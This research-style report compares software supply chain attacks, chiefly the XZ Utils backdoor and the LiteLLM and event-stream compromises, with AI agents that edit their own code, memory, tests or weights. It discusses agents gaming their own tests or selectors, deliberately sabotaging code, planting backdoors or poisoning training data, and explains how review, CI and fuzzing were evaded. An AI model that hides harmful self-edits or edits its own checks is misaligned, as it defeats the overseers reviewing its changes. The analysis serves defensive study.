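# Lessons from software supply chain compromises for AI agents that propose changes to themselves

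## How a change becomes running software, and how an agent can edit itself

A software supply chain is everything between the people who write a program and the people who run it: the code repository, the libraries the program uses, the machines that build it and the sites that distribute it. A supply chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust, such as a library, a build system or an update. Often the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, hidden code that gives someone access or control that users did not grant. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library in many Linux systems, came from one of the project's own maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes and publish releases.

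AI agents now write a good deal of software, including some of their own code. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written much of its own later versions, with humans reviewing the work. Whether such an agent could get a harmful change past its reviewers, as human attackers have, depends on what each check between a proposal and a running program verifies.

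### From a commit to a user's machine

Suppose a volunteer writes a three-line fix for an open-source library that crashes when it reads a configuration file with an empty line. She records the fix as a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files with a message, a date and an author's name. Git, the version control system most projects use, computes an identifier from the commit's contents, so anyone who has the identifier can tell whether the files have changed since. The author's name is much weaker evidence, because anyone can enter any name unless the hosting service ties it to a login.

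She then opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to review the change before they merge it. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines removed and added. Approval shows that someone with authority looked at the diff and did not object, but that person may not have understood everything the change does. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers may easily spot obvious errors in the diff but often cannot detect subtle logical ones. A change can also break modules that depend on the edited code but do not appear in the diff.

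Studies of code review comments suggest that reviewers pay little attention to security. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) reports that Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft found few comments about defects, and that those "mainly cover small, low-level issues". *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) puts the share of comments about security at roughly 1% and adds that test files get less discussion than production code. Comment counts probably understate what reviewers look for, since a reviewer who checks for a security flaw and finds none has nothing to write. The lack of discussion of test files is harder to explain this way, and it matters for the next check.

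While the reviewer reads, continuous integration (CI), the automated building and testing of each proposed change, runs the library's tests. A pass shows that the code did what the tests check, in that environment, on that run. A test for the volunteer's fix would feed the library an empty line and confirm that it no longer crashes. It would still pass if the library had also begun to open a network connection. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Bai and colleagues examined 1,030 recorded runs of AI agents from seven frameworks and found 170 patches that passed the functional tests even though they left out a protection, repaired a flaw inadequately or added a new one. Review by a language model did not reliably catch these patches either. Contributors also often submit tests along with their code, so whoever wrote a change may also decide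 what counts as passing.

Next a maintainer merges the fix into the main branch. If the repository enforces rules on that branch, the merge shows that the change met them, so the protection depends on what the rules require. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification that tries to define such rules, with graded requirements for source control, builds and records of origin. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists weaknesses that include authors who alter a change after approval, projects that exempt documentation from review, and administrators who switch a protection off and then on again. It also covers automated accounts that can submit changes without a second person's review, and recommends requiring two human reviewers whoever or whatever wrote the change. It offers no remedy for three other problems: two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves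 without reading, and a harmful change that looks harmless to a careful reviewer.

Every check so far has examined source code, but most users never run source code. A build system fetches the source and the libraries it depends on, runs a compiler and various scripts, and produces a release artifact, the file that users install. A successful build shows only that some machine turned some inputs into this file. Anyone who controls the machine, the build settings or the inputs can change the result without changing the reviewed source. SLSA's example of a simpler substitution is The Great Suspender, a browser extension for which an attacker published software that did not come from the expected source. Even an excellent review of that source would not have covered the published software.

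The project then signs the artifact with a private key, and users' machines verify the signature with the matching public key. Verification shows that the signer held the key and that nobody has altered the file since. If a corrupted build server holds the key, it will produce valid signatures on bad files. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, so it provides more information than a plain signature. One kind records provenance, meaning which source, build process and builder produced the file.

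Release usually means uploading the artifact to a public registry such as npm, which serves JavaScript packages. The upload shows that someone had valid credentials for the project's account. Most npm package pages link to a source repository, but GitHub, which owns npm, acknowledged in *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) that nobody verifies the link and that it does not point to a particular commit. Provenance records can provide a verified link to the source commit and build instructions. npm's *Generating provenance statements* says this link lets developers audit a package but does not guarantee that the package is free of malicious code.

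Finally, a user's package manager downloads the library, often as a dependency of another program the user wanted. The package manager can confirm that the file is the one the registry holds under the requested name. But that name may be wrong, since attackers upload malicious packages with names that resemble popular ones. A user who installed the library a year ago may also receive the volunteer's three lines through an automatic update.

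An earlier version of the SLSA specification defined source as material that people directly authored or reviewed, and traced provenance no further back. That limit is sensible when the author is a person, but where to stop is less obvious when the author is a program built from source that its predecessor wrote.

### What a self-edit can change

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Here, the scaffold means all the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. The model consists of weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced.

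Many agents have these same parts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which internal states the agent can modify on its own, using its past actions and feedback. A self-edit is a change an agent proposes to its own scaffold, weights, training data or tests. A self-modifying agent is one whose later versions come partly from its self-edits. Only some self-edits leave text that a person can read.

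| Target of the self-edit | What a person can read | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Plain text, though its effect on the model is partly guesswork until someone runs it | Restoring the old text |
| Memory | Text entries; it is harder to foresee which tasks will retrieve them | Deleting the entry and anything the agent derived from it |
| Tools and skills | Code or written procedures | Removing the tool and any copies |
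| Scaffold code | An ordinary diff | Reverting to an earlier version |
| Tests | An ordinary diff, but one that changes the standard for later edits | Restoring the tests and rechecking what passed in the meantime |
| Training data | Individual examples, usually too many to read in full | Retraining, if a model has already learned from the data |
| Weights | Numbers with no readable diff | Restoring an earlier copy, which also discards every other change since |

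A change can be easy to read but hard to judge. An edit of a few lines to the rule that decides when an agent stops testing can affect every task it does afterwards, so the size of a diff is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting a malicious skill also does not always remove its content from the agent. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an agent retrieved a malicious skill and copied it into new skills that it wrote, where it remained after the original was removed.

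Most current methods change things in the readable part of the table. Of the 108 methods in the survey, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the scaffold's control code or the organisation of several agents, and 14 change weights. None of the 14 commercial and community products the survey examined publicly documents lasting weight updates learned from a user's repository. Companies also train new models, and agents may help write the training code or data, but neither users nor reviewers of the scaffold would see that work.

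### The loop of proposing, testing, selecting and deploying

Zhou and colleagues give the general procedure a compact form. Write the agent at round *t* as Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ), where S stands for its memory, skills, tools and context, H for the code and workflow that organise its work, and θ for the weights. The agent attempts a task and leaves a record of its actions, τₜ, and feedback on the outcome, fₜ. An update mechanism U uses these to propose a candidate:

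C = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

If the candidate C passes the selection step, it becomes the next version of the agent, Aₜ₊₁. Otherwise the agent stays the same, and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ. The accepted version then runs in deployment, and its records are used to make the next proposal.

This resembles the volunteer's pull request, with the difference that an accepted change alters the author of the next one. It also makes the test result harder to interpret. Suppose the agent repairs a bug, passes the tests and stores a lesson from the episode. The tests checked the repair. They did not check the lesson, which may be wrong everywhere else. To learn whether the agent has improved, one has to compare the old and new versions on separate tasks q under the same computing budget B, and estimate the average gain:

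ΔJₜ = E[s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B)]

Here s is the score on a task. Even a positive ΔJ is evidence only about what s measures. An edit that speeds up every repair but weakens a security check on rare inputs would raise the average score if no task in the comparison scored security.

In the research literature, machines do most of the selecting. The survey records the evidence each method uses to build, revise or choose its updates: 99 of the 108 use execution outcomes such as test results, 43 use judgments by a model, and 5 use human judgments. This is close to running CI with no reviewer. Products vary more. Google's Gemini CLI holds automatically extracted memories and skills until the user approves them, while Claude Code writes memory directly and lets the user inspect and edit it.

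It also matters whether the agent can edit the selector, the process that chooses which versions to build on. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, the selector lay outside the code the agents could change. Some evidence supports this separation. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, summarised by Zhou and colleagues, the verification scores that agents gave themselves could stay near perfect while their performance in a sealed deployment test was low or falling. An external audit that could reject updates improved results across six models.

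### Three routes to a harmful self-edit

A harmful self-edit can come from an outsider who corrupts the agent, from unintended drift, or from deliberate sabotage by the agent, which makes the agent itself the untrusted contributor. The diff might be the same in each case, so a reviewer may not be able to tell which happened. NIST instead distinguishes attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. Drift and sabotage by the agent both fall into the last category, but this report needs to separate them because a drifting agent has no reason to hide anything.

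An outsider can corrupt an agent without modifying its code or its model. Roesner and Kohno assume an attacker who can only supply a benchmark, a set of tasks on which the agent evaluates and improves itself. In some of their experiments, later versions of the agent wrote vulnerable code for ordinary tasks. The agent is following its improvement procedure faithfully, so the useful question for a defender is where the benchmark came from. The same question applies to skills and tools that an agent picks up from public sites.

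An agent's behaviour can drift without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and distil strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the exercise and 54.4% with those strategies in its context. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had altered the weights or planted anything in the memory. The experiment measured responses to harmful requests, so it does not show an agent inserting flaws unasked.

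Another of their tests comes closer to this kind of drift: agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. The same agents failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time, but that is corruption by an outsider, because someone put the malicious code there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adopts the same idea of drift through "seemingly benign development dynamics" and studies it in memory and tools. Inconsistency can also do damage. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to the NIST notice, reports that the same agent often produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and argues that agents can pose a threat without being misaligned. If a self-modifying agent's edit works in one trial, that is therefore weak evidence about the next run.

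Finally, an agent may propose a harmful change on purpose. Reviewers worry most about a strategic agent, one that chooses present actions for a later goal and takes its reviewers' reactions into account. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed several ways this could happen, including code backdoors that would help future misaligned models and poisoned training data for those models. Their inclusion in the report is not evidence that the model had done any of these things. In August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

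A strategic agent would be the hardest kind for the checks described above to catch. It might have written some of the tests, and it could learn from past reviews which files people read closely. A better test would probably catch drift, because a drifting agent is not trying to pass by deception. The same test helps against a strategic agent only as long as the agent cannot edit it or work out what it does not measure.

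## XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

The compression software XZ Utils centres on a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin and a small group began the project, which then had another name, in 2005. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), package installers and the Linux kernel came to rely on the software, while Collin maintained it mostly alone and unpaid. In early 2024 his co-maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, published two releases that contained a backdoor.

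The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify its server to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The systemd library they add to do this loads liblzma. Freund (2024) traced this route in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the attack public. When the server started, the altered liblzma redirected a function that the server calls while checking a login key. Later analysis showed that the holder of a specific private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Other users could still log in, but more slowly.

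### Useful patches and a campaign of complaints

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a file of editor settings. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical artifact. Cox (2024) compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* from the mailing lists and commits and found the early patches harmless even in hindsight. But in November 2021 Jia Tan also replaced a function in another project, libarchive, a library for reading archive files, with a less secure variant, and that project merged the change. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether it was related to the later attack.

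Most of Jia Tan's work was routine. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line Jia Tan changed in XZ Utils and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan contributed over 500 patches across several GitHub projects. Collin's later review found eight malicious commits in XZ Utils.

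Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan produced many of the translations with automatic tools, and they expect language models to make it easier to earn trust this way. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool so that no person gains a reputation from them. If the contributor is itself an AI agent, a long list of accepted changes is even weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because an agent can build one in far less than two years.

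Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's patches when the complaints began. On 22 April 2022, a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that Collin had not merged another. On 19 May, a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take a bigger role. He added that something had to change because his resources were too limited.

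In June the messages became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on the 7th. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care, and reminded the list that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that he was sorry but "the community desires more", and proposed that Collin give up one of the two versions. Kumar then asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

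Cox thinks that someone created these accounts to push Collin into sharing control, and that it worked. The evidence that they were fake is fairly good. Their addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data, and The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) reported that the encryption keys of those using Proton Mail dated from the day of their first posts or a few days earlier. A user can generate a new key for an old address, so the accounts may have been older. But Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the list in that period, six of whom posted only then, so a stranger who complained and vanished would not have stood out much.

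The pressure campaign may only have sped up a handover that would have happened anyway. Collin needed help, and he had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the emails.

Jia Tan gained authority in small steps. In November 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached both of them. In December the project moved to a GitHub repository that Jia Tan had created, and on December 30 Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the first clear sign of commit rights. The right to publish releases came later. Jia Tan signed the Git tag for version 5.4.2, but Collin made and signed the files that users downloaded, according to Collin's review notes on Tukaani, the project's website. Cox is therefore slightly wrong to date Jia Tan's first release to that version, in March 2023. Jia Tan made the files for 5.2.12 and for every version from 5.4.3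 to 5.6.1. In 2018 a volunteer had also handed control of event-stream, a JavaScript package, to a stranger, but Jia Tan did far more work before gaining authority than that stranger had.

### A backdoor in two places

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan committed several binary files to the project's test directory. Two of them, one named as a deliberately corrupt archive and the other as a large valid one, contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. A compression library needs such files to test that it reads valid input and rejects damaged input. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the directory's README had explained that many of the files were made by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better source code than the files themselves.

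The script that activated the hidden code was only in the release archive, not in the repository. When XZ's maintainers publish a release, they upload an archive of the source code and build scripts generated by their tools, which saves distributions from generating the scripts themselves. The archive therefore always includes some files that the repository does not. Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February, and its archive included one of these extra scripts with malicious additions. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and linked it into liblzma. Freund noted that the repository copies GitHub automatically provides for each release lacked the malicious script.

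A person who read the whole repository would have found two opaque test files and nothing that turned them into running code. Someone who read only the build scripts in the archive might have noticed a strange passage in one of them, but would have had to work out that it used files in the test directory. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that the attackers changed the code that generates the build instructions, rather than the C code or the files that directly control the build. The paper also describes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from one another, and shows that it keeps the backdoor out of liblzma.

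The XZ Git repository contained malicious test files but not the code that triggered the backdoor. Freund linked to the commit that added the files. Collin (2024), in *xz backdoor*, considered deleting them from the project's history, which would have meant dropping eight commits, but left them in place because they were "harmless without the trigger code that was never included in the Git repository". Published accounts conflict on this point. Przymus and Durieux write that the attacker "did not push malicious code" with the commit rights gained in 2022, but their own timeline dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, and they also count eight malicious commits. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by describing the attackers as embedding the whole multi-stage backdoor in the repository.

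### Why the checks did not stop it

Collin's notes on Tukaani, which go through Jia Tan's commits one by one, suggest that he was still paying attention. He had fixed a memory leak in one contribution and reverted another that he disliked. Before the official release of version 5.4.5, he noticed wrong file permissions and ownership data in its archive and asked about them. Jia Tan would not admit to the simple mistake that seemed the most likely cause. Collin then compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

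That comparison could have exposed the backdoor, but Collin applied it to a release without one. He has not explained what he checked before 5.6.0. Jia Tan also wore him down on small things by persisting. Collin thought one set of technically sound additions to the library was useless, but Jia Tan kept insisting and, in Collin's words, "eventually I gave in". In January 2024, Collin gave honest review feedback about a compression setting, which he later said gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor's files.

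Nobody had to approve Jia Tan's commits by then. If the project had required a second reviewer, that person would have been Collin, and he would have been looking at binary files that nobody could read in a diff and whose stated purpose was normal. Mandatory review would have given him a chance to ask how Jia Tan had made the files, but it is hard to say whether a tired volunteer in the last days before a release would have asked.

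The automated tests did not catch the backdoor either. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan had set up much of the project's continuous integration and expanded its tests. Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use the malicious files in any tests, while Collin says that the test script automatically picks up every file in the directory and tries to decompress it. If Collin is right, the tests ran on the backdoor's own files and would be expected to pass, because they checked only whether the library handled each file as a valid or a damaged archive.

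Fuzzing tests a program by automatically feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service does this for important open-source projects. Jia Tan changed XZ's OSS-Fuzz setup twice. In March 2023 Jia Tan asked Google to replace Collin's contact address with Jia Tan's own, and Collin approved. In June an account called Hans Jansen contributed patches that used ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts. The stated reason was a small gain in speed, and Collin himself reworked the code. In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch ifunc off in its builds of XZ because it was incompatible with one of the service's error detectors. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact with a history in the project, and the change was quickly merged.

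The backdoor later used ifunc to take control early in the server's start-up. The July request probably mattered less than Lins and colleagues imply when they treat it as a way of avoiding detection. The incompatibility was real, and Cox allows that the change may have been innocent on its own. Freund's analysis also shows that the malicious script inserted the backdoor only during Debian or RPM package builds (RPM is the format Fedora and Red Hat use), so an ordinary fuzzing build would not have contained it. The episode does show that the author of the code could decide which parts of it an outside service tested, and a Google security engineer confirmed that OSS-Fuzz leaves this choice to each project's developers. A self-modifying agent that could make the same choice would control part of its own selector.

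The distributions had the last chance to check the package before users installed it. They received an archive from the project's official page with a valid signature from Jia Tan, an official maintainer who had made the file. Comparing the archive with the repository would have turned up the malicious script along with many harmless generated files, but distributions had no routine for telling them apart. In Duo's *Carefully Crafted Campaign Led to XZ Utils Backdoor*, Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, said that open-source developers are not very good at vetting updates to the software they depend on, and that anyone who had looked closely would have spotted this malicious update.

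### What was visible beforehand

Most of the preparatory changes would not have justified an accusation. Projects add speed optimisations, change contact addresses and move their websites to GitHub, as XZ did in January 2024. Jia Tan configured Git to ignore the name of the build script that later contained the trigger. Lins and colleagues consider this an essential preparation, but Collin disagrees. He says that the standard tools generate a file of that name along with several others, and that ignoring it was correct.

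A few changes left evidence that someone could have found at the time. The clearest example is from late February 2024, when Jia Tan edited the build's test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The build compiles a tiny program and enables Landlock if this succeeds. Jia Tan's version had a stray full stop at the beginning of a line, so the program never compiled and the build never enabled Landlock. The full stop was visible in a public diff, and the commit lists Collin as the person who applied it. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop. Nobody has established what the sabotage was for. It played no part in the OpenSSH backdoor, because Landlock protects the xz command and not the library.

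These traces appeared among harmless irregularities. One archive for version 5.4.4 was far too large because Jia Tan had used the wrong compression level. In the same release, the version tag pointed to a commit that belonged to no branch. Collin knew about both, found ordinary explanations and moved on, as most maintainers would. Flagging every such irregularity would have produced many alarms in the two years before the attack, almost all of them false.

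On 4 March 2024, soon after the release, Valgrind, a program that detects faulty use of memory, began reporting errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. The backdoor caused the errors because it was written for a different memory layout. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files and said they had been regenerated from a fixed random seed to make them easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours. Valgrind had detected a real problem, but the people who saw its warnings reported them to the maintainer, Jia Tan, who was the attacker.

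### The rush to distribute, and the discovery

Jia Tan and several helpers pressed the distributions to adopt the new version. Starting on 27 February, Jia Tan emailed a Red Hat employee to get it into Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen returned after months of silence to ask Debian to update to 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history supported the request. Debian updated two days later. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

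The attacker may have had a reason to hurry. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and systemd merged the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route to OpenSSH. Cox reports the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's guess that the attacker knew the change was coming and sped up the schedule. Przymus and Durieux instead link the timing to upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases, though both explanations could be true.

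Andres Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was measuring performance on a machine running Debian's unstable version when he noticed that SSH logins used a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Most of the delay came from the backdoor searching tables in memory for the function it was built to redirect. Freund had also seen Valgrind errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found the same code in the XZ project's own archives.

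The attacker had tried to make this kind of investigation difficult. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and it was restricted to package builds. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, thought this restriction was probably meant to stop investigators from reproducing the problem. He alerted Debian and a private list for distributions on 28 March and published his findings the next day. He wrote that someone might have broken into Jia Tan's computer, but he thought this was the less likely explanation because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

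### How far the releases spread

The malicious versions had been public for 33 days when Freund reported the backdoor. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's case record, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, they had reached Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, and the package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc. These were mostly development or fast-moving editions, such as Fedora Rawhide, the Fedora 40 beta and Debian's unstable and testing branches, which few production servers run. Some machines that received the package were not vulnerable. Arch does not modify OpenSSH to use systemd's library, so OpenSSH on Arch never loaded the backdoor.

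Debian returned to an earlier version of XZ Utils on 28 March, then stopped its builds to reinstall its build machines in case the malicious code had affected them. Red Hat reinstalled all its own systems that had run the affected Fedora versions and found no evidence of further tampering. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and disabled the repository for several days. This left outside researchers without the main public copy of the evidence when they wanted it. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

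Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits and the earlier archives Jia Tan had built, from 5.2.12 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious in those archives. On 29 May 2024 he published clean releases without ifunc support, which he had removed even though he found nothing malicious in the patches that introduced it.

Copies of the backdoor remained available after the clean-up. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public site for ready-made software environments, still contained it. Other people had built their own images on top of these, and Binarly found more than 35 affected images in all. The true number is probably higher, because Binarly searched only for Debian-based images in a list of repositories it had compiled by hand, and checked only those built directly on the first 12. It asked Debian's maintainers to remove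 their images, but they left them in place. The practical danger is small, since an attacker would need the private key, network access to the container and an SSH server running inside it. However, anyone who builds on an affected image can copy the backdoor into a new one without changing XZ.

### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the backdoor. Within days of the discovery, Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) argued that the code and the long preparation were sophisticated enough to "scream nation-state operation". A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the effort was abnormally sophisticated, but that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a criminal group or a single developer was behind it. The attacker's patience and skill suggest access to resources, but they do not point to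 any particular country.

The time zones recorded in Jia Tan's commits are weak evidence of location, though several people tried to infer one from them. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, issued a correction after realising that some of the revealing entries were probably Collin's commits, which Jia Tan had reapplied. Collin confirmed that they sometimes recorded work under each other's names by agreement, and that routine Git operations can rewrite the dates. Anyone can also choose the recorded time zone by changing their computer's clock settings.

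The number of people who took part is equally uncertain. Kumar, Ens and Jansen behaved as if they were working with Jia Tan, but Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. Jansen's role matters most, because the ifunc patches could have been an honest optimisation or part of the plan. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) argues that the person or group responsible may never be found. Collin promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but as of August 2026 he had not finished it.

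## Package registries: event-stream in 2018 and the hijacked releases of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 the volunteer developer Dominic Tarr handed event-stream, a JavaScript library he had written for processing streams of data, to a stranger who offered to maintain it. That November the package had over 1.5 million downloads a week and more than 1,600 dependent packages, according to *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks.

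### A dependency that attacked one application

On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released event-stream 3.3.6, which added a small package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. A reviewer would have seen a new name in the dependency list. The package seems to have done what it advertised, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times*. The harmful code came in a later version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1. Package managers usually accept small dependency updates automatically, so users of event-stream received the harmful code without any further change to event-stream.

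The target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the attacker encrypted the harmful code and hid it in a file disguised as test data. The code decrypted only inside Copay's project. When a Copay developer ran one of the release scripts, the code altered the application before packaging. On customers' devices, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay first said that no public release contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

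The code did nothing for everyone else, which largely explains why it went unnoticed. A scanner that installed the package and monitored it as it ran would have recorded normal behaviour unless it imitated Copay's build. Tests in the dependent projects would have passed because the advertised function worked. npm also believes the attacker added one of the decoding steps to defeat tools that analyse running code. A person who read the published file could have noticed the deliberately obscured code, but few people read the code of their indirect dependencies.

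The attack eventually came to light after nodemon, a development tool that depended on event-stream, began printing a warning about an outdated function and users tried to find out why. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* dates the first public complaints to 19 November. The next day, a user named Ayrton Sparling reported a suspected attack to the event-stream project. The registry's security team heard about it only on the morning of 26 November, when the story was also spreading on social media, and removed both packages that day.

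Snyk says the attack went undetected for two and a half months, but it counts from the release that added the dependency, so the malicious version was available for less time than that. Download estimates range from Snyk's 8 million to CNCF's 12 million. Neither figure is a good measure of harm, because the code could steal only from Copay's customers.

### Worms that publish themselves

Most attackers in the 2025 and 2026 hijacks stole a token instead of asking a maintainer for access, and they published at once. A token is a string of characters that lets a program act for an account without a password.

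Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, automated the hijacking of packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the developer's other packages and so spread to their users. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Developers and security researchers noticed the worm within about a day, but it is less clear how the attacker got into the first account. A second wave followed in November.

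On 11 May 2026 researchers at the security company Aikido found a related campaign, "Mini Shai-Hulud", in which attackers had published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI). One of the two was the official client for Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM, an open-source tool that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, had already been compromised by then. Its *Security Update* (2026), published in May, reported that this campaign had not affected it because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that client.

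### LiteLLM in March 2026: a security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM's automated pipeline ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The project had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so when attackers compromised Trivy, the pipeline fetched the bad copy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read all of those credentials, although it needed none of them.

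On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they bypassed the official release process and the source on GitHub stayed clean. Reviewers therefore had no change to review, and the project's tests never ran on the files that users received. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

LiteLLM says that the compromised versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the registry and the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, which is later than LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine. While the versions were live, users and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM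 installations fetched whatever version was latest. Customers who ran the official Docker image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies.

A download does not always result in a theft, and one automated system can download a package many times. Under the headline *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) writes more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from that many organisations.

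People noticed the malware because it was badly written. It started copies of itself in an endless loop until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Callum McMahon, who sent one of the 13 reports PyPI received, used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm that the package was malicious. Claude also suggested the address to write to, as Willison (2026) notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

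The attackers tried to slow this down by using a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the problem (Proulx, 2026, *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*). Users of XZ Utils had likewise sent their early warnings to the attacker. A project's issue tracker is a poor place to report a compromise if the attacker may control the project's accounts. The reports to PyPI avoided this problem.

Afterwards, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline and replaced its long-lived PyPI credentials with Trusted Publishing, in which the registry accepts short-lived tokens from a named build service. It also compared its earlier releases with the matching commits on GitHub and found no discrepancies. These measures addressed an attacker who steals a publishing key and bypasses the pipeline, but the next attacker went through the pipeline itself.

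### LiteLLM in October 2026: two stolen tokens, one attacker

The October attack began in May, when an employee mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents open pull requests. The company noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But it never cancelled the master key, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

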